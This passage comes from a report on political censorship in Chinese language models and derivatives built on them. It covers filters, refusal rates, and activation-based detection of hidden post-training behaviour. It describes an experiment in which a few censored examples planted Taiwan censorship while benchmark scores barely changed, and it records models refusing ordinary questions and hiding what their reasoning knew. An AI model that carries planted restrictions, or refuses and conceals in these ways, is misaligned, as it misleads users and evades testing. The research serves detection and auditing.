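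All five services could block a question before the model answered it (input blocking) or stop an answer that the model had begun to write (output blocking). Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some questions after searching the web. Input blocking was very consistent. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions in all five runs, including one about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Output blocking was much less consistent. Of 349 questions whose answers a service blocked at least once, only 29 had their answers blocked every time. The question is the same on each run, but the model words its answer differently, so the output filter checks different text each time. Someone who asks a question once may therefore get a full answer that the service would have blocked on another attempt.

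Web search may increase output blocking by bringing sensitive material into an answer. Among questions that passed DeepSeek's input filter, the service answered 88 percent when it skipped the search and 22 percent when it completed one. But DeepSeek chose when to search, so the searched questions may already have been more sensitive.

Ablove and colleagues also recorded 57 short refusals that the models generated themselves, 36 of them from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's refusals all used the same wording, ending with a description of the model as "an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". Naseh and colleagues got exactly this wording from the released weights of DeepSeek-R1, so a company that downloads a DeepSeek model may avoid the website's filters but still get this refusal.

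The models' own restrictions were less reliable than the input filters. When a model itself refused a question, it did so in about three out of five runs on average. The researchers asked Qwen five times why China had dismissed its foreign minister Qin Gang. One answer called the change a normal rotation of officials, while the other four mentioned the official explanation of "lifestyle issues" and reports of an affair. This inconsistency may be one reason Chinese companies use filters as well as training.

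### Filters on APIs

Wrappers normally use an API, which may have different filters from the same company's website. DeepSeek's API seems to have blocked relatively little in early 2025. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) used it to ask R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from the archive of deleted articles that Naseh and colleagues also used. The API returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for four topics and an empty reply for eight, or 1.9 percent in all. DeepSeek's website blocked 38 percent of Ablove and colleagues' Chinese questions at least once. Part of the gap must come from differences between the studies, since the website questions were meant to trigger censorship and the researchers asked each one five times.

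Other APIs block more. *InfoOps Bench* found that Moonshot's API blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China sent to Kimi K3.

### What R1 censors without a filter

R1's weights contain strong restrictions, since the canned replies and refusals that Naseh and colleagues recorded came from the released model, running outside DeepSeek's website. Their main set of 10,030 English prompts cannot show how often R1 censors political questions, because they kept only prompts that it censored. The set would have been about the same size if R1 had censored half of 20,000 candidates or a tenth of 100,000. Calculating the rate would require the number of candidates R1 answered normally, which Naseh and colleagues do not report.

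A second set of questions gives a better estimate of how often R1 censors sensitive topics. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 questions on each of 96 topics, and the researchers counted all 2,880, whether or not R1 censored them. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90 percent of the questions on 86. The lowest rate was 67 percent, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that led to a mass famine. R1 censored 77 percent of the questions about the Dalai Lama. These rates do not describe everyday use, because the researchers chose the topics for their sensitivity in China.

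Whether the model censors also depends on the task. Naseh and colleagues had R1 summarise and translate English versions of 1,965 deleted Chinese articles, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and saw no censorship. So a wrapper that summarises news reports may appear unrestricted, while a chatbot built on the same weights refuses direct questions about the same events.

The researchers translated the 10,030 prompts with GPT-4o, and R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81.3 percent in Korean and 61.2 percent in Farsi. As with Qwen3 in Finnish, the restrictions seem weaker in some languages, perhaps because those languages received less attention during training. But the figures are not evidence that R1 is stricter in English than in Chinese, because the set contains only prompts that R1 had already censored in English. It leaves out any that R1 would censor in Chinese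 alone, and R1 might answer some of the English prompts on a second attempt.

DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored far fewer of the same prompts. Naseh and colleagues accessed it through Microsoft's Azure cloud, where it gave a canned reply to 1,296 prompts and openly refused 48, or 13.4 percent in total. Most of this censorship probably comes from the weights, since Microsoft is unlikely to have added paragraphs praising China. The figure is not V3's general censorship rate, because the set excludes every prompt that R1 would answer, whether or not V3 would censor it.

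Still, the gap between R1 and V3 shows that a wrapper's behaviour can depend heavily on which of a company's models it uses. The six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored almost none of the prompts.

Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B allows a more direct comparison of weights and service. When Naseh and colleagues ran it themselves, they found only 13 clear refusals among the 10,030 prompts, mostly about Tiananmen. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website, although they give no figure. Most of QwQ's open refusals therefore seem to come from the serving layer, and a company that downloads the model would avoid them. QwQ's answers may still have contained soft censorship, which this count would miss.

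### DeepSeek's reasoning and its final answers

Qiu and colleagues also compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers in the replies from DeepSeek's API. For 72 of the 646 topics (about 11 percent), the reasoning used words from the topic's name but the final answer used none of them. This happened most often with topics in law, politics and history, and never with 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal. The measure is crude, because an answer can discuss a subject in other words, but some of the answers were plainly about something else.

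Qiu and colleagues then tried to estimate what R1 would have answered if nothing had interfered. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's output as the "expected" answer. R1's actual answers contained words such as "government", "law", "transparency" and "oversight" less often than the expected ones. On broad social issues, R1's answers more often contained "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

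This second comparison is weaker evidence of censorship. V3 has restrictions of its own, so its answer is not a neutral standard. V3 may also have treated the reasoning as a document to assess. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "comment", "dimension", "objective" and "suggestion", which one would expect in a review of someone's argument.

The 72 mismatches could come from the weights or from DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek has not said whether any filter acts between the reasoning and the answer, and Qiu and colleagues could not tell from outside. But a model can produce such a gap without a filter. In one of Naseh and colleagues' tests, QwQ's reasoning included the fact that the army had killed many people in Beijing in June 1989. The reasoning then described the subject as too sensitive to discuss, and the answer was a refusal to summarise the events. The researchers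 were running the model themselves, so a filter on Alibaba's website could not have caused the refusal.

The two studies of R1 also disagree about how often the model reasons. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 skipped its reasoning when it censored a question, and it censored nearly all of their Chinese prompts. In Qiu and colleagues' test, also in Chinese, it produced reasoning on all but 12 topics. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the earlier study found more censorship because it tested distilled models, but that study's high rates came from R1 itself. More likely, the results differ because Qiu and colleagues asked R1 to comment on a named social issue, and many of their topics, such as public health and the economy, were milder than Naseh and colleagues' direct questions. DeepSeek's API may also have run R1 differently from the released version. Testing the downloaded weights with the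 same 646 requests would help explain the difference.

### Looking for restrictions inside Qwen

Researchers can also look for a restriction in a model's internal calculations, without relying on its answers. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) did this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* by comparing Alibaba's pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version that the Brazilian legal platform and the Ugandan chatbot use. Their method uses activations, the numbers each layer of a model calculates as it processes a text.

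The first step is to run the Instruct model on thousands of ordinary prompts and record its activations. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers then train the pretrained checkpoint until its activations on these prompts are as close as possible to those of the Instruct model. For each prompt x, training reduces the quantity

loss(x) = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖² / (‖sₗ(x)‖² + ε)

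Here sₗ(x) is the Instruct model's activation at layer l, and rₗ(x) is the activation of the checkpoint in training at the same layer. The numerator measures how far apart they are. Dividing by the size of the Instruct model's activation keeps the deepest layers, where activations are largest, from dominating the sum. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Post-training changes a model in many ways, such as teaching it to answer questions in a helpful tone. These general changes show up in responses to ordinary prompts, so the retrained checkpoint learns to reproduce them. Few ordinary prompts concern Chinese politics, so the checkpoint has little chance to learn any special treatment of that subject.

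In the last step, the researchers give both models new prompts and measure the remaining distance between their activations. They used 518 groups of ten prompts, each on a different theme. Claude wrote the prompts without being told what behaviour the researchers were looking for. A large distance means the Instruct model is doing something that its behaviour on ordinary prompts does not predict.

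The group on politically sensitive Chinese topics had the largest distance of all 518, 4.4 standard deviations above the average. When the researchers repeated the procedure with the pretrained and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 as a control, the same group fell below average. This suggests that the result for Qwen comes from something specific to its post-training, rather than from a general effect of teaching a model to follow instructions.

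The finding fits the view that a builder who starts from Qwen's pretrained checkpoint avoids some political restrictions in the Instruct version. But the method measures only the difference between the two versions, so it cannot detect a slant they share. It also does not show how the Instruct model answers a question about Tiananmen, because the researchers measured activations before the model generated any text. The method cannot establish whether Alibaba intended the difference.

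The signal was also modest. On a separate set of test prompts, sensitive Chinese topics scored 4.3 for Qwen and 1.8 for a DeepSeek model of about the same size, while eight models with deliberately planted behaviours scored between about 5 and 67 on their own triggers. All the models in the study had 7 to 9 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about a model as large as R1.

### Models reached through an intermediary

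OpenRouter sends each request to a host, which may be the model's developer or another company running the published weights. When the developer is the host, some of its filters can still apply. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, used OpenRouter to test Alibaba's Qwen3 Max. Sensitive prompts sometimes returned HTTP error 400, a standard code for a rejected request, which the study attributes to a filter on the server. This explanation is plausible because Alibaba's own chat website returned the same code when it blocked a question in Ablove and colleagues' test.

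An error code shows that something other than the model rejected the request, but hidden instructions leave no such trace. If a host instructs a model to avoid political subjects, the refusal will look as if it came from the weights. A host could also instruct a model to answer more openly, which would hide a restriction that other customers would meet. Some hosts also compress the weights to save memory, or serve a slightly different release under a similar name, and either change could alter borderline answers. This uncertainty applies to the CEIAS results too, though an independent host would have little reason to insert Chinese positions into answers about Australia.

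A tester can separate the model's restrictions from the hosted service's by running the downloaded weights with no system prompt, putting the same questions to the hosted version several times, and recording the host's name and any error codes. Restrictions that appear only in the hosted version must come from the host or from a difference in the model it serves. Outsiders cannot run this test on a model whose weights are private. Even for an open model, the results hold only for the hosts tested, and a developer whose product uses the model can switch hosts without telling customers.

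*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* advises organisations with strict requirements about Taiwan to consider running models locally and testing them independently. Running QwQ locally would remove most of its open refusals, but R1 would still give its canned replies about Taiwan.

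## Tests of models fine-tuned from Chinese and Western originals

A company that trains a downloaded model further may weaken its political restrictions, leave them unchanged or add new ones. Tests of the original model cannot show which happened, so a few researchers have tested derivative models directly. Most of them studied models built on Qwen or DeepSeek, and the most detailed figures come from Japan.

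### Refusals in Japanese models built on Qwen

Ito and Takaguchi found that four Japanese derivatives of Qwen refused far fewer sensitive questions on average than Chinese models did, though one came close to the Chinese level. Their 300 questions come from a simulated version of China's official safety test, which the China Electronics Standardization Institute and Fudan University published in August 2024. A hundred questions deal with each of three topics: overthrowing the government, harming national security or China's image, and splitting the country.

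The researchers put each question in Chinese to 25 open-weight models. Seventeen were Chinese, nine of them from the Qwen family, and four were versions of Meta's Llama. The other four, which the researchers call only A, B, C and D, were Qwen derivatives from three Japanese companies. A program then searched the 7,500 answers for set phrases. It counted phrases such as "sorry" or "cannot answer" as refusals, and phrases such as "as an AI language model" as reservations. One answer could count as both.

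Answers containing these phrases, in percent:

| Models | Refusal or reservation | Refusal | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models | 40.7 | 36.4 | 19.1 |
| 4 Japanese derivatives | 11.7 | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| 4 Llama models | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 |

If the Llama average measures ordinary caution, the Chinese models exceeded it by 34.9 points (40.7 − 5.8) and the derivatives by 5.9 points (11.7 − 5.8). The derivatives therefore kept about 17 percent of the excess (5.9 ÷ 34.9).

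The scores behind that average varied widely. A and B refused or hedged on none of the 300 questions, C on 11 percent and D on 35.7 percent (107 questions), a higher share than eight of the 17 Chinese models. A customer choosing among these four products could have picked one that answered every question directly or one that refused or hedged about as often as a typical Chinese model.

The 17 percent also depends on the models used for comparison. All four derivatives came from Qwen, and the nine Qwen models averaged 54.2 percent, well above the other Chinese models. Measured against Qwen alone, the derivatives kept 12 percent of the excess. Nearly all of the Llama average comes from one model, Llama 2 13B, which scored 21.3 percent while the other three scored between 0 and 1.3. Without it, the share kept rises from 17 to 28 percent. Two of the remaining Llama models are from the first generation,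 which Meta released only as pretrained checkpoints. These models had not been trained to refuse requests, so their low scores don't show that Western models are more open.

A fairer measure would compare each derivative with its own original, but readers cannot do this because the study does not name the derivatives. Japanese companies have built on both Qwen-14B, which scored 64.7 percent, and Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 44.7 percent. D kept about 55 percent of its original's refusals and reservations if it came from Qwen-14B, or about 80 percent if it came from Qwen2.5-32B.

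The absence of refusals from A and B is just as hard to interpret. All four derivatives had gone through continued pretraining on Japanese text, so this step alone cannot explain why two of them refused nothing. Ito and Takaguchi do not determine the cause. The makers of A and B may have started from pretrained checkpoints, which would have refused less to begin with, or they may have added fine-tuning examples that taught the models to answer.

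Liu and colleagues argue that restrictions in a model's weights carry over to every copy and fine-tuned version. They did not test derivatives, and A and B suggest that the claim is too strong for explicit refusals. It may hold better for the content of answers, which Ito and Takaguchi's program did not examine.

### What the phrase count misses

One of the 300 questions asked how to use online platforms to support "divisive actions" within Taiwan's democratic movement. Derivative C replied that such activities violate China's constitution and that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China. When asked how to stir up support for Uyghur independence, derivative D called the independence movement illegal, violent and destructive. A Japanese company is unlikely to have trained its model to give either answer.

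In the translations Ito and Takaguchi quote, neither answer contains a phrase from their list, so their program would probably have scored both as normal replies. Qwen-14B answered the same Taiwan question by declining to give advice on illegal actions, which the program could detect. C's answer is more openly political than Qwen-14B's but would lower C's measured rate. The true rates for C and D may therefore be higher than 11 and 35.7 percent. The zeros for A and B are somewhat more reliable, because Ito and Takaguchi also read individual answers from those models and confirmed that much of the political character was gone.

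The reservation count has a different weakness, because it partly measures style. Qwen 1.5 7B used phrases such as "as an AI language model" in 46.7 percent of its answers. The newer Qwen 2 7B used them in only 1.7 percent, even though it refused more often. A Japanese company could lower its model's count by training it to write in another style, without changing any political position.

The researchers also stopped each answer after 100 tokens (words or parts of words), so a later refusal would not count. They asked only in Chinese, whereas most customers of a Japanese model write in Japanese. Continued pretraining on Japanese text might have changed the Japanese answers more than the Chinese ones. The practice test also omits the most sensitive subjects, including Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong, the Tiananmen massacre and Charter 08 (a Chinese pro-democracy manifesto), so A and B might still refuse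 to discuss any of these.

### Official positions in a Japanese company's model

For the China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence*, Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies and studied the content of their answers instead of counting phrases. They distinguished two kinds of slanted answer, which they call hard and soft propaganda. Hard propaganda is a short, firm statement of the government's position in official slogans, usually without the headings and lists of a normal chatbot reply. Soft propaganda looks like an ordinary answer but plays down criticism, dismisses it as bias or surrounds it with the government's achievements.

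One of the ten companies was ABEJA, a listed Japanese firm backed by Google and Nvidia. The Japanese economy ministry has given it grants of 100 million yen to develop new models. The researchers tested its ABEJA-Qwen2.5-7b-Japanese-v0.1, which ABEJA built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they asked in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, the model briefly listed the allegations and added the Chinese government's denials. After several attempts it produced an answer in Chinese. In one reply it described itself as an Alibaba Cloud product "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government".

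The wording of a question could also lead the model to repeat an official claim. When the researchers used the Japanese name for the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, the model acknowledged the Japanese presence there. When they added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it said the islands had been Chinese territory since ancient times.

These answers are good evidence of inheritance, because ABEJA had no reason to train its model to give them. It is less clear how ABEJA's own training changed the original model. Colville and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seemed almost free of information control at first. It could discuss Tiananmen in several languages, and its slant was mainly soft propaganda on a few topics, such as religious freedom and human rights in Tibet. ABEJA's model produced hard propaganda on religious freedom and China's international reputation.

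The derivative thus looks more restricted than its original. This may be because the original behaves the same way in Japanese, but the researchers report no Japanese results for it. ABEJA's training may also have disturbed the more polished answers Alibaba had taught the model. Asking both models the same questions in Japanese would help show which explanation is right.

The newer Qwen3 model in the same study refused questions that Qwen2.5 answered, so a company that replaces an older Qwen model with a newer one may introduce restrictions that its product didn't have before. In English, Qwen3 strongly defended China's actions in Xinjiang, but in Thai and Hindi it cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

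In Japan, the label "domestic" can also hide a model's origin. Ito and Takaguchi note that some of the 19 derivatives they listed count as "domestic base models" in projects run by the economy ministry and a national research agency.

### National and regional models

Several governments support models for their own languages, and many of the developers start from a foreign model because that is cheaper than pretraining their own. For example, AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, makes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. It built version 4 on Qwen3-32B, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025).

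Colville and colleagues found that this version repeated Chinese propaganda in some languages but not in others. They do not say which languages or how often. The inconsistency could be inherited from Qwen3, which also answered differently in English, Thai and Hindi. They also used a compressed version of the model, and compression has occasionally brought back restrictions that retraining had seemed to remove. They say they checked compressed models against fuller versions, but only on some questions.

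AI Singapore has since released a successor, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, whose model page lists Qwen3.6-27B as the upstream model and describes post-training in English and Southeast Asian languages. The results for version 4 may not apply to it, because both the original model and the training have changed. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) measures how well the new version and Japanese and Korean models such as Swallow, EXAONE and A.X reflect cultural values, but does not test for censorship. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) likewise tests cultural understanding and safety. It found that some national models were much less accurate about their home countries than foreign models.

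Local adaptation can give an official Chinese position a new justification, as it did in NurAI, the Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek V3. When Colville and colleagues asked it in Malay about supporting Taiwan's democracy, it said this went against an "Islamic perspective" that recognises the one-China principle. When they asked whether Xi Jinping was a dictator, it replied that Muslims should not label people hastily without knowing the real situation. Malaysia's government also follows a one-China policy, so the Taiwan answer need not come from DeepSeek. The answer on Xi is closer to DeepSeek's usual response, which dismisses such labels as a matter of personal values.

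NurAI's slant varied by language and topic. In Malay and Indonesian, it said only good things about China's international reputation. It answered questions about Xinjiang with hard propaganda, but not similar questions about Tibet or Taiwan. On some other sensitive subjects, however, its Malay and Indonesian answers were more balanced than its English ones and cited Western news reports. Zetrix has not released the weights, so outsiders cannot tell which of these differences come from DeepSeek's training, Zetrix's training or the instructions and documents that the chatbot receives.

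Builders can also add restrictions that protect their own governments. Colville and colleagues tested K2-Think, which a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (K2-Think is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2). They asked about abuses in prisons that the UAE ran in Yemen. The English answer gave the facts, but the Arabic answer described the same information as unreliable and included the UAE's denials. The researchers thought the rhetoric resembled the Chinese government's. Alibaba would have had little reason to train Qwen to protect the UAE, so this restriction probably came from the later developer or from Arabic text that repeats the official version.

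In a similar case in India, the company Ola Krutrim announced plans in February 2025 to run DeepSeek on Indian servers. Lingua Sinica's *Leapfrogging to Autocratic AI* reports that the adapted model censored criticism of the Indian government, and the China Media Project compared it with a version from another Indian company, Yotta Data Services. In Colville and colleagues' summary, Indian models built on DeepSeek refused questions about prime minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. A filter or a system prompt could produce such a refusal without changing the weights, so the case is better evidence about hosted products than about fine-tuning.

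### The effect of search and sources

A builder may connect a model to a search engine and expect current sources to correct its slant. Colville and colleagues tested whether this works by comparing Kimi-K2-Thinking on Hugging Face, where it had no internet access, with the chatbot on Moonshot's international website, which did.

The version without internet access stayed close to official Chinese positions on Xinjiang, religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. When the researchers asked in English about organising cross-border protests, without naming a country, it answered as if the user were in China and had to obey Chinese law. The online version gave balanced answers about religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, using sources such as Human Rights Watch and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. When asked about China's reputation and Xinjiang, it began an answer based on foreign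 sources, then stopped and showed a refusal.

Colville and colleagues think access to outside sources explains most of the difference. The comparison cannot establish this, because Moonshot had also given the online version further training and a filter. The explanation is plausible, though, and if it is correct, the answers of a product built on Kimi will depend partly on the sources its maker chooses. That can go wrong, as it did when NurAI was asked about China's human rights record and cited only two Indonesian newspapers, both of which have cooperation agreements with Chinese state media.

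### What the China Media Project's method can show

Colville and colleagues conclude that no company's models were completely free of information guidance, but a company fails this test if one of its models gives a single guided answer. The ten companies also include Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and Moonshot, as well as makers of derivatives. The study gives percentages for one DeepSeek model, but only for its replies to a single question. It doesn't report the total number of questions or an overall rate for any model, so it cannot show how often a typical customer would get a guided answer.

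The researchers took care to run most models outside the developer's website, start a new conversation for each question and keep the randomness settings constant. They repeated a question only when the first answer looked doubtful, which helps to confirm a suspicious result but may miss a restriction that appears only occasionally. They also knew which models had Chinese origins when they judged the answers, and they report no results for derivatives of Llama or Mistral. Such results would show how often a model with no Chinese ancestor gives an answer that looks like soft propaganda.

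One of their techniques, "think token forcing", deserves particular caution. The tester writes the first words of a model's hidden reasoning and lets the model continue. The researchers started the reasoning of a small Qwen3 model with a sentence about remembering what its fine-tuning had taught it to say about China, followed by the number 1. The model completed the list with rules such as staying positive and avoiding criticism. Colville and colleagues take this as a sign of the instructions behind its answers. But the opening sentence presupposes that such rules exist, and a language model will usually continue a list whether or not the items reflect its training. Testing the same opening with another country's name, or in a Western model, would have been a useful control.

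The method is better suited to showing what inherited slant looks like. A count of refusals would have missed NurAI's religious argument and the effect of the name Diaoyu. Ito and Takaguchi's quotations, together with the ABEJA case, show that official Chinese positions can survive a foreign company's training. Colville and colleagues saw similar patterns in derivatives from California and Germany, including most of the models they tested from the start-up Bespoke Labs. How often this happens is still unknown, because the only rates for such derivatives come from four unnamed models.

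### Derivatives of Western models

Researchers have seldom compared the left-right lean of a commercial derivative of Llama, Mistral or GPT with that of its original. The Oversight Board's test of Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, covered only the original. The nearest evidence comes from India, where several companies and research groups have adapted Western models to Indian languages. In *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues tested whether six such "Indic" models reflect Indian opinion better than six global ones.

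The test used 94 questions on which Indians and Americans differ, taken from an international opinion survey. Some are plainly political, such as whether military rule would be a good way to govern the respondent's country. On that question, 30 percent of Indians chose "very good" and 63 percent of Americans chose "very bad". The Indian model Sarvam-M gave a 98 percent probability to "very bad".

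For each question, the researchers compared the model's probabilities with the answers people gave in each country. Their similarity score, Sim, is 1 when two sets of answers match exactly and falls towards 0 as they diverge. They then calculated

tilt = [Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)] / [1 − Sim(India, US)]

A positive tilt means the model is closer to Indian opinion, and a negative tilt means it is closer to American opinion. The denominator adjusts for how much the two countries disagree. Suppose a model's similarity is 0.5 to India and 0.6 to the United States, and the two countries' similarity to each other is 0.6. The tilt is then −0.1 divided by 0.4, or −0.25, which is a quarter of the way from neutral to fully American.

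Sarvam-M leaned towards American opinion, with an average of −0.22. Mistral 3.1 24B, the model it was built on, leaned the same way, but less. Training for Indian users therefore did not remove the tilt and may have increased it. Telling the models to answer as an average person in India, or asking in Hindi, made little difference on average.

Three other Indian models were built on known Western originals, Airavata and Gajendra on Llama 2 7B and Aryabhatta on Gemma 7B. Before the adjustment for disagreement between the countries, all three scored close to neutral, although their originals leaned towards American opinion. Training may have weakened an inherited slant. But a model that spread its answers almost evenly across the options would also score close to neutral, and some of these models showed signs of having simply become less capable. On questions about Indian customs, Gajendra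 answered 45 percent correctly, compared with 57 percent for its Llama original. Airavata and Sarvam-M also did worse than their originals, and only Aryabhatta improved, from 50 to 53 percent.

The results suggest that adapting a model to a country's languages does little to give it that country's views. The same may be true of a Japanese or Malay version of Qwen. The survey also covers subjects such as alcohol and Iran, so a model can be closer to American than to Indian opinion without leaning left or right.

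### How much training it takes to change a model's values

Developers who want to change a model's values often use a reward model, which scores answers during post-training. A reward model is usually a language model trained on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models keep some of the values of the language models they come from, even when they are trained on the same pairs.

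Researchers asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every word in its vocabulary. Models built on Meta's Llama tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

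To find the source, the researchers compared the language models themselves. For each possible one-word answer, they calculated

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

where p is the word's probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama. The score is high for words that Llama prefers and negative for words that Gemma prefers. The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from affecting the result. In a comparison of two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,000 entries and "Love" the second lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. The same difference between achievement words and relationship words appeared in the small models' pretrained checkpoints, so post-training was not its only source.

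Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with the same data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training but levelled off about a third of the way through, without closing. In further runs with different amounts of data, the difference shrank substantially only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed widely after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team used a method designed to preserve parts of the original model.

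The experiment matches originals and training data more closely than any of the tests of Chinese derivatives, but it measures broad values, not political positions. A builder might need fewer examples to remove a canned reply about Taiwan than to change a preference for "freedom" over "love", which is more diffuse. The finding is most relevant to soft slant. Fine-tuning on a few thousand legal or customer-service examples probably won't replace values a model learned in pretraining.

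Studies disagree about whether left-right lean begins in pretraining. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning text in every training set they examined (*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, 2025). Most pretrained checkpoints already showed political positions that matched their training text, and these persisted through post-training. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) instead places pretrained checkpoints near the centre and finds that training them to follow instructions moves them to the left. Measurement may explain part of the disagreement, because pretrained checkpoints answer questionnaires poorly, as Rozado also found, and erratic answers can average out to the centre. If Ceron and colleagues are right, a builder cannot avoid the lean by starting from a pretrained checkpoint.

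Deliberate training can change a model's political leaning. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) describes PoliTune, a 2024 project that made left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the same model by training copies to prefer one kind of answer over another. According to *POW* (2025), Rozado has also shifted models' answers by fine-tuning the models on politically slanted text.

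Ordinary fine-tuning may change the scores too. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) studied a popular questionnaire that places people on a left-right and a libertarian-authoritarian scale. Fine-tuning and rewording the prompts both changed the models' results, but fine-tuning on political text had no more effect than fine-tuning on other text. If a derivative of Llama scores differently from Llama, the difference may therefore have little to do with politics. To find out, a tester would need to reword the questions several times and compare the derivative with another copy of Llama fine-tuned on unrelated text.

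## Training experiments: what passes through distillation and training text

When an AI product avoids a political subject, outsiders usually cannot tell which stage of training caused it. In a training experiment, researchers choose the starting model and the training examples, so they can trace a change in behaviour to its cause. Qiu and colleagues warned that DeepSeek's restrictions could spread to products without users knowing, but they tested only DeepSeek's own model. Other researchers have studied whether restrictions could spread through distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers, or through training on text that a government has shaped.

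### DeepSeek's six distilled models

Naseh and colleagues gave the 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored to the six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it. Each model censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent of them (roughly 15 to 30 prompts). Size made little difference among the four models built on Qwen, which range from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The largest of the six, built on Llama with 70 billion weights, had the lowest rate.

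Most of these few cases concerned Tiananmen. R1 skips its written reasoning when it censors, but the students usually wrote some reasoning first, which did not always make sense. When one prompt asked how questions about Tiananmen Square were affecting "our virtual citizen credits", the student introduced itself in its reasoning as DeepSeek-R1, an assistant developed by a Chinese company, then gave R1's standard refusal. Naseh and colleagues think some censored answers may have been among the roughly 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used for the distillation. The student's description of itself supports this, since a model built on Qwen or Llama would be unlikely to call itself DeepSeek-R1 unless it had learned to do so from DeepSeek's samples.

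Later writers have sometimes misreported this result. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites Naseh and colleagues as showing that R1's censorship "transfers to models distilled from it", but they found almost no censorship in DeepSeek's distilled models. Their evidence that censorship can transfer comes from a separate experiment, in which they deliberately added censored answers to the training data.

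### Adding censored answers on purpose

Naseh and colleagues started with a published set of 1,000 reasoning examples. They added up to 30 questions about Taiwan, each with R1's canned reply, and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result. They then asked the fine-tuned model 200 other questions about Taiwan. With 30 added examples (2.9 percent of the training set), the model censored its answers to 191 of the 200 questions, or 95.5 percent. With ten added examples, it censored 82 percent.

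The wording of the added answers mattered more than the variety of the questions. Choosing ten questions that covered different aspects of Taiwan raised the rate only from 82 to 84.5 percent. Replacing the ten canned replies with one fixed refusal sentence raised it to 98.5 percent, probably because one repeated sentence is easier to memorise.

The censored examples did little harm to the model's other abilities. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, was 84.6 percent without them and 81.2 percent with 30. With one example, it was already 81.0 percent, so the drop did not grow with the number of examples and may be due to chance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score rose slightly, from 41.9 to 43.4 percent. A company that tested a new model only on math and science would not notice that it had stopped answering questions about Taiwan.

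But the training also affected other subjects. As the number of Taiwan examples grew, the model censored more questions on ten other sensitive topics, none of which appeared in the added examples. It also answered more biology, chemistry and physics questions without writing out its reasoning first, though those answers were not necessarily wrong. The Taiwan replies had no reasoning either, so the model seems to have learned to omit it along with the political content.

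Together with the low rates in DeepSeek's own students, the experiment suggests that the builder's choice of answers matters most. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, largely about logic, reasoning and programming, probably contained few censored answers. It is less clear how many would have been enough to pass on censorship. Ten censored answers made up about 1 percent of the experiment's small training set, and 1 percent of DeepSeek's would be 8,000. Naseh and colleagues did not vary the size of the set, so they cannot say whether the share of censored answers or their number matters.

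The choice of student model is another weakness. Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to take official positions on some subjects, so the 30 examples may have strengthened an existing tendency as well as teaching a new one. Repeating the experiment with an American model would show how much of the effect depends on starting with a Chinese one.

### Why other researchers found more censorship

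In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) tested three of the same distilled models and got very different results. They used 1,455 prompts that the Chinese Communist Party would probably find objectionable and counted both refusals and cases in which the model skipped its reasoning.

Results for the same three models, in percent of prompts:

| Distilled model | Censored, Naseh and colleagues | Refused, Cyberey and Evans | Skipped reasoning, Cyberey and Evans |
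|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.26 | 25.0 | 59.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.29 | 32.4 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.30 | 43.6 | 74.8 |

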